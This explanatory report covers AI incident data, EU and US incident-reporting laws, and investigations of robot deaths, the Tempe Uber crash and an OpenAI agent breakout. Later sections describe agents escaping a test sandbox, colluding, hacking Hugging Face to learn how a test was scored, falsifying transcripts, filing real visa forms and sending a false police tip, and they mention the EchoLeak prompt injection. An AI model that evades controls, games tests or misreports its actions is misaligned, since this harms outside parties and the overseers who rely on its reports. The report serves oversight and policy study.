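| Compensation | 33 | 11 |
| Firing | 19 | 11 |
| Worker death | 17 | 8 |
| Unemployment | 8 | 4 |
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 |

Some incidents matched several terms, so the columns add up to more than the totals of 126 and 57. "Scheduling" produced no false hits but matched only six incidents, all about software that assigns shifts. Overall, 45% of the hits were kept after a closer reading, the same share as in the Ohio study of robot injury claims. A few of the paper's smaller counts differ between its text and its table, but the total of 57 is the same in both.

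Ledford concluded that the two databases could not support comprehensive policy on protecting workers. That seems right, though the study tests coverage of physical accidents less well than coverage of labor issues in general. The seven search terms did not include "injury", and only "worker death" was about physical harm. An article about a robot that broke someone's arm would have matched only if it also contained one of the seven terms. Ledford reports no agreement rate for the study's manual decisions and acknowledges that they required considerable judgment, because a story often mentions labor only in the background.

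The counts of 57 and 600 also can't be compared directly, because the first covers every country and year in the database and excludes future threats, while the second covers one country for 19 months and includes them.

News reports capture some harm that injury records miss. Ledford's categories for the 57 incidents include overwork and fatigue, as well as physical harm. A reporter can interview warehouse workers about a quota and name the software that sets it. But news reports yield few cases, and the Ohio study of robot injury claims had almost 19 times as many as all the labor-related incidents Ledford found.

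### What the studies of children and corporate filings add

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents in which a child plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. A study of the AI Incident Database alone would have had a small and possibly unusual sample, while the combined set mostly reflects how the OECD's software identifies incidents.

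The most common specific harm to individual children was sexualization, such as fake nude images of classmates, with 316 cases. Jiao and colleagues caution that this ranking reflects what gets into the news. A slowly growing dependence on a chatbot may be just as common, but it seldom produces a single event that a journalist can report.

Jiao and colleagues also assigned each incident one main failure. Human, organizational and deployment problems accounted for 779 incidents, misuse for 297, technical failures for 196 and privacy problems for 59. They conclude that testing models alone can't prevent most of the documented harm. This is plausible, but the split depends on the rule of one failure per incident. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a technical failure.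 They noted that no person had confirmed the alert before the police responded, but the rule left this second failure out of the totals.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared press accounts with what companies tell their investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers found 1,901 incidents for which at least one company involved had made suitable filings before and after the event. In 950 of them, neither filing mentioned the type of AI risk involved in the incident.

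Even the other half contains little information about accidents, because a general warning was enough for a match. Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" could count as disclosing a particular chatbot's errors. The companies reported the actual incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. Filings are therefore a poor substitute for news reports as a source of incidents, and little help in checking those reports.

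Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents. These companies run some of the most widely used AI systems and also attract the most reporters. Either could explain the concentration, and the data are not enough to determine how much each contributes. Smaller companies and those outside the English-speaking world probably have incidents that never reach any of the three databases.

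Amazon's bear spray accident is among the 950. The company's annual reports from February 2018 and February 2019, before and after the accident, mention no harm from AI. This omission did not necessarily break any rule, since one warehouse accident is unlikely to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size.

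## Legal duties to report AI incidents

Several new laws require AI companies to report certain incidents to a government agency. Press-based databases, by contrast, include an accident only if a journalist hears about it. Most of the new laws apply only if the AI played a part in causing serious harm, whereas the US order on automated car crashes applies whenever the system was on.

Wei and Heim found that as of July 2025 only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and inform the authorities. Because this duty covers only illegal content, it would not obviously apply to dangerous but lawful advice from a chatbot. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

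### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models behind today's chatbots and AI agents.

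Both duties use the same definition of a *serious incident*. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

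The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but most of the harms have to be serious. Near misses don't qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes how to interpret these terms for high-risk systems. Serious harm to health would include any condition that requires a hospital stay and any psychological illness that keeps someone from significant life activities. By contrast, the head of the US product safety agency says that psychological harm is outside the agency's authority. A disruption must be irreversible to count, which excludes many disruptions. A one-day power cut would probably not count if the grid recovered fully, but it might if it destroyed equipment that takes years to replace.

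The Act doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious before it must be reported. The Commission nevertheless wants reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The provider of a credit scoring program would probably not have to report one loan refused because the program wrongly marked a person as unreliable, but it would have to report that the program rejected everyone from certain neighborhoods.

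### How the AI must be linked to the harm

A provider must report under Article 73 once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Under the Commission's draft, a malfunction is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it.

This test would exclude the warehouse robot that was switched off when a worker tripped beside it, and the one that was driving at the far end of the aisle when a box fell. It would include the robot that misread a clear walkway and hit someone. The robot that braked late is a closer case. The worker would have broken an ankle even if the robot had braked on time, but the fracture would have been milder. The harm "in its concrete form" therefore depended on the late braking, so the test arguably covers it.

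Indirect causes count too. The Commission gives the example of a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose a harmful treatment. It would exclude harm from wrong and unexpected use of the system, but include harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Providers and regulators are likely to disagree about which misuse was foreseeable.

The medical example is also somewhat misleading, because Article 73 limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. A provider of diagnostic software would normally report a patient's injury under the EU's medical device rules instead. A count of Article 73 reports would therefore leave out most injuries from medical AI.

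### Deadlines and the duty to preserve evidence

The amended law, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires providers to report an incident as soon as they have established the link between it and their AI system, and at most 15 days after they become aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

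A company that uses a high-risk AI system may learn of an incident before the provider does. It must then inform the provider immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The provider must then investigate. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. The Commission's draft mentions software updates and changes to log files as possible examples. This rule could make attribution much easier than in most injury records, where nobody preserves the software that was running at the time. National authorities must also report every serious incident to the Commission, so an EU-wide count is possible in principle.

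### When Article 73 starts to apply

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the EU adopted that July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to those covered by product safety laws.

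The amendment did not change the date for the chapter that contains Article 73, which has led sources to give different dates for the reporting duty. The *Article 73* page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, as the date the article takes effect. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The bank's interpretation makes more sense, since a provider can hardly report on a "high-risk system" before the rules that define one apply.

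Even then, systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore use an old hiring program for years without its provider being required to report serious incidents.

Incidents involving warehouse robots will probably be reported under the machinery rules rather than directly under the AI Act. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act applies most directly, and the Commission must write requirements that reflect Article 73 into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. The regulation also narrows the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, which would rule out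 a model that only finds a robot's quickest route. A model that detects people in the robot's path would still qualify.

Software that monitors workers may count as high-risk because it is used in employment, even though it doesn't control machinery. From December 2027, its provider might therefore have to report a serious injury caused by the work pace the software set. But the provider would first have to learn of the injury and connect it to the software.

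### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines. These can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

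The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Once a company becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to file an initial report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. It must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

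The initial report must identify the model, the harm, the victims and the chain of events. Signatories send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis, with the model's relevant outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. Few of the injury and complaint records described earlier include a comparable analysis.

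The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. A case could therefore go from a newspaper to the AI Incident Database and then into a company's confidential report. Signatories may combine several similar incidents in one report, so there could be fewer reports than incidents.

Under the Code, companies don't have to report each near miss, but a report on a serious incident should include any related pattern of near misses that the company has found.

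### The state laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop *frontier models* to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the beginning of 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three laws define "critical safety incident" identically.

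Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One covers theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, and another covers loss of control over a model with the same result. The third covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

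| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
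| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the state deadlines. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but that makes little difference if hardly any incidents meet the definition.

### The Hugging Face break-in

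In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and placed the models, running as AI agents, in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. One of the two models involved had not been released.

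Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so under California's law only the category for deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered whether the incident met each of its conditions. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this or had used every available means to complete the task. The test was arguably not "designed to elicit" the behavior, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the break-in was far removed from an event that kills dozens of people.

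Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law might well not apply. According to GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials later said that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would probably have led to the same result if they had been in force.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, because the AI Act's definition does not list cyberattacks among the harms. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear, since the break-in caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or obvious serious harm to property. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

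The Code of Practice supports a duty to report, because it lists cyberattacks among the incidents with a five-day reporting deadline. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions if the two conflict, so the Code cannot easily add a new kind of serious incident to the law. OpenAI had still promised to report such breaches by signing the Code, which gave it a good reason to notify the AI Office even if the Act alone did not require it.

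*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover a model that only its developer uses. The Act's preamble offers some support, since it refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model (European Commission, *Recital 115*). If the duty covered only released models, it would miss accidents during testing, when companies may have removed the usual safeguards.

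Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient, and the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The visa forms and the federal process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent escapes its limits, as Fischer and Presta point out. The federal government began building a reporting process in October 2026, shortly after Anthropic disclosed much less harmful incidents.

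In one incident, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the episode and the government's response.

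The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

Those practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It does not count if it was caused primarily by an outsider manipulating the agent, for example with instructions hidden on a web page. The agencies define near misses separately and provide channels for reporting both near misses and control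 incidents.

Hoefer thinks the visa forms look like a control incident, which seems right, although someone could dispute whether 20 unusable applications were "significant". The Hugging Face break-in easily fits the definition.

| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | Probably not reportable |
| SB 53 | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Almost certainly not reportable |
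| Federal voluntary practices | A control incident | Probably a control incident |

Of the three definitions, only the federal one does not depend on how much harm followed, but it requires more judgment than the automation trigger for cars. A carmaker can check whether its system was on, while an AI developer has to decide what the agent's instructions allowed and whether its departure from them was significant.

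### Arguments for wide and narrow duties

The strongest reason to require more reports is that authorities could learn of a danger before it causes a disaster. Arnold and Llerena argue that under a law limited to mass deaths or enormous damage, governments will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. They also see the state laws as circular, because a company must decide whether an incident involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe before it has to report. An investigation after the report should answer those questions.

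GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious events. No EU rule required an independent investigation of the break-in, and the evaluator METR looked into it only because OpenAI agreed. Reports could also help other developers, since a weakness in one company's test environment may exist in another's.

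The main arguments for narrow duties are that broad ones would raise costs and produce too many uninformative reports. Companies already complain that the AI Act's terms are vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). One event can also require reports under several EU laws, although A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that the Act contains provisions to reduce this overlap. The authorities also have limited capacity. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible for using the Commission's enforcement powers had 36 people when those powers took effect.

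The US car safety regulator raised its crash-reporting threshold to filter out minor bumps to stationary automated cars, which gives some support to the concern that reporting rules can capture too many trivial events. An AI developer that runs thousands of agents could produce far more reports if it had to report every uninstructed action.

Companies also worry about lawsuits, because a candid report shows what failed and when staff knew about it. The Commission has tried to reduce this worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal. That statement does not prevent someone who was harmed from suing.

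Arnold and Llerena propose a compromise in which companies would file only a brief notice for a wide range of incidents and a detailed account for the most serious. Companies could report less urgent events periodically, in combined and anonymized form. This would answer much of the objection about cost, but incidents in combined reports would be harder to count. A regulator might learn that agents had left their test environments 40 times without knowing whether the cause was 40 separate faults or one recurring fault.

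Wider definitions would still leave out many AI systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticize the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the resources used to train a model. They cite research from June 2026 that found a publicly available model running on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with it, so the developer may have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use, and would collect reports from everyone in the supply chain.

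### Delays, and what the public can see

Most of the legal deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, which may be long after it happened. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the roughly two months it took to find and report the incident. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would not have made Anthropic notice the tip sooner.

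Companies have also delayed reporting incidents after detecting them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

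The public sees very little of what companies file. Article 73 and the Code of Practice require companies to send reports to authorities but do not require anyone to publish them. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a different episode, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), published on a consultancy's website, the Commission would not say when the report had arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Without the date, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met its deadline.

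Hennis also doubts that the wiki episode met the legal definition of a serious incident. If companies sometimes report out of caution events that fall below the threshold, a future count of EU reports will include some that the law did not require, and it would be a mistake to treat every report as a confirmed serious incident.

California's public records law exempts the incident reports the state receives, but from 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face break-in comes from Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's voluntary technical report and METR's inquiry.

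## Investigations and lawsuits that examine the cause

To investigate the Hugging Face break-in, METR read the agents' logs and questioned OpenAI's researchers. An ordinary injury report or complaint usually contains only what the person filling in the form already knows. Investigators can obtain logs, compare witnesses' accounts, work out the order of events and test whether the accident would have happened under different conditions. This work can take months, so few accidents are investigated this way, and most of those involved a death or had already attracted attention.

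### FACE investigations of two robot deaths

On July 21, 1984, a robot pinned a 34-year-old worker against a steel pole at a metal-casting factory. He died five days later. An epidemiologist and two engineers from NIOSH's FACE program visited the factory the following month, according to the agency's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*. They filmed the robots at work and interviewed other operators, the foreman, the colleague who found the worker, and the rescue crews.

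The robot repeated a fixed program of 27 steps. A safety rail with an interlocked gate was supposed to keep people away from it, but the investigators found a 32-inch gap beside the gate and a 19-inch gap at the other end of the rail. The worker had an air gun, and colleagues thought he had gone in to clean scrap metal off the floor. They had seen him inside before while the robot was running and had warned him. About three weeks before the accident, he had finished a training course that prohibited going inside while the robot was running.

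The robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague who could not see him heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. The rescuers gave up on one handheld controller and had to fetch another from a different robot.

An injury log would probably have recorded only that a robot pinned a worker. NIOSH's visit uncovered several things an employer could fix, and the company fenced off the gaps. NIOSH also warned that steel posts meant to stop a runaway robot arm can create places where people get trapped. It nevertheless concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim". A separate NIOSH alert about the same death emphasized that the back of the robot had trapped the worker outside the arm's working zone, in an area he apparently thought was safe. Both accounts could be true, but an analyst might code the first as unsafe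 behavior and the second as a hidden hazard.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, summarizes an inquiry by Washington State's FACE program into the death of a warehouse worker at a water bottling plant in 2015. A driverless forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because its sensors detected an object, probably a piece of plastic caught on its forks. The worker apparently reached under the raised forks and removed the plastic without pressing the emergency stop. The forklift then restarted by itself, and the forks came down on him.

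The investigators' account suggests that the accident resulted from the automatic restart and the space under the forks, which the sensors probably did not cover. Someone who saw only the result would think the forklift had failed to detect a person. Schoonover and colleagues list three recommendations, all about employers' procedures and training, but they do not recommend that the manufacturer make the forklift wait for a person to restart it. The plant later bought long-handled tools so that workers could remove plastic from a distance (Claims Journal, 2019).

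FACE investigations are voluntary, and NIOSH runs them to prevent further deaths, not to penalize anyone. Investigators rely heavily on visits, interviews and other agencies' records. For example, after a death involving a robot in 2001, Michigan's branch of the program, MIFACE, obtained the autopsy results, the police report and a video. Such sources can show where a person stood and what the machine did, but they often can't explain why its software made it act that way.

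### The Tempe crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, had much better data on a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave investigators the car's data, which they used to compile the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

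| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path toward the car |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
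| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Recognized an emergency but withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The car detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, so "failed to detect a pedestrian" would be the wrong label. Its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking across the road.

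The late response was partly a design choice. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake hard if that could still prevent a collision, but not if it could only make the impact less severe.

Investigators could also check what the operator told them. She said she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log showed she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed a television program had been playing on her phone for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the final three minutes.

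To find out whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, police returned to the road at night with the same car and an officer standing in for Herzberg. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. Volvo, which built the car, also simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system turned on. Uber had arranged for that system to be off whenever Uber's software was driving. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and it had an interest in a good result.

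### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB ends an investigation with a statement of *probable cause*. In the Tempe crash, it found that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It attributed most of the contributing factors to Uber, which had assessed risks poorly, supervised operators weakly and done too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one and rarely reviewed the video of them. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

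The statement omits the software's classification errors, which appear in the NTSB's findings. The agency reasoned that an experimental system will have limitations, so safety depends on the company's precautions against them. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix.

Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, put more emphasis on Uber's role. He called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). A critic on the website Visual Expert objected that the probable cause singles out the operator and ignores the contributing factors.

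The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars that were steering themselves hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The agency again focused on the drivers, naming their failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and citing distraction, overreliance on the automation and, in one case, alcohol. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in one crash. In the other, it listed a design that let the driver go about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

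The Ford investigations also found that Ford's cars did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, so the company had no reliable way to learn of crashes it was supposed to report to the federal regulator. The NTSB concluded that the regulator's database of driver assistance crashes is probably incomplete.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate transportation accidents, but METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only on terms that OpenAI accepted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with METR on seven questions. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models valued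 at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published version.

METR had planned a two-day visit, during which it worked from about 285 selected transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The extra time allowed them to correct some mistakes. For example, they had thought one recurring term meant a phase of a project, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

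OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received test problems they could not solve as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat. The Decoder's early article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, based on OpenAI's first announcement, reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to want information about how the test was scored. They had assumed that the scoring checked how they reached an answer, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. Discovering this required access to both the agents' reasoning and the actual test.

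METR also describes the limits of its evidence. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples METR found were small tests.

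The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The inquiry also did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

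METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its account of what the agents did is the best available, but it provides much less evidence about what OpenAI should have done differently.

### Data that can separate similar causes

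Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for deciding which records an investigator needs. They divide possible causes into three groups. *System factors* come from how a developer built the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a faulty tool. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues stress that this label does not imply a humanlike mind.

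Suppose an agent with access to a company's email sends a confidential contract to a stranger. The explanations below apply the framework to show different possible causes of that same result.

| Possible cause | Type of factor | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A safety filter missed a malicious instruction | System | The filter's logs and recent changes to its code |
| The user's request was ambiguous | Contextual | The exact request |
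| The email program substituted the wrong address | Contextual | The program's version and error log |
| The agent treated text in an email as a request from the user | Cognitive | The email, the agent's written reasoning and its actions |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A malicious email might succeed only because the filter missed it and the agent then followed its instructions, and each failure has its own remedy.

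Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker obtain private data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public information does not show whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Copilot's reasoning might settle the question, but Microsoft has not published it. Investigators would still need to treat that reasoning with caution, because what a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its answer.

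METR had good evidence on two of the three groups. The impossible problems and the agents' contact with each other were contextual factors. The transcripts also showed that agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, which suggests that they failed more in choosing an action than in understanding the instructions. METR could not examine most system factors because its inquiry did not cover training.

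Investigators also depend on developers keeping records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Investigators who started six weeks after an incident might therefore find that the inputs and outputs had been deleted or never stored. Longer storage would help investigators but would also put users' private conversations at risk for longer. GovAI recommends that reporting laws specify which data developers must preserve.

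### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person working most closely with it can take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers initially blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters and the control room's design had misled the operators.

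The robot deaths fit this idea in part. The worker in 1984 chose to enter the robot's area despite warnings, but the safety rail, which he had not designed, had a gap wide enough to walk through. In the forklift case, the worker did not use the emergency stop, but the manufacturer had designed the machine to restart if the stop was not used. The recommendations in both cases focused heavily on workers' behavior.

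The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's definition. The operator had more control than the definition suggests, since the NTSB found that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the agency also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to prevent. Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

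Press coverage of the NTSB's findings supports Elish's argument less well. Insurance Journal named Uber before the driver in its headline, and FreightWaves blamed only the company in its own, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Two headlines are a tiny sample, and both appeared after a long investigation. Elish's argument may apply better to the first days after an accident, when reporters know little beyond who was at the controls.

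The idea doesn't fit the Hugging Face break-in, because no human operator was supervising each agent. Attention could still shift away from the company, because METR's report describes the agents' behavior in detail, but the inquiry didn't cover the managers' decisions that made that behavior possible.

Anyone compiling statistics should therefore record contributing factors as well as the main cause. A tally of only the NTSB's probable causes for Tempe and the two Ford crashes would show three driver failures and no software or management failures.

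### What lawsuits add

US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Injured people must therefore gather their own evidence, and the main way to get a company's records is *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In the lawsuits over the TruDi surgical system, for example, discovery could reveal whether the AI feature was on during the operations.

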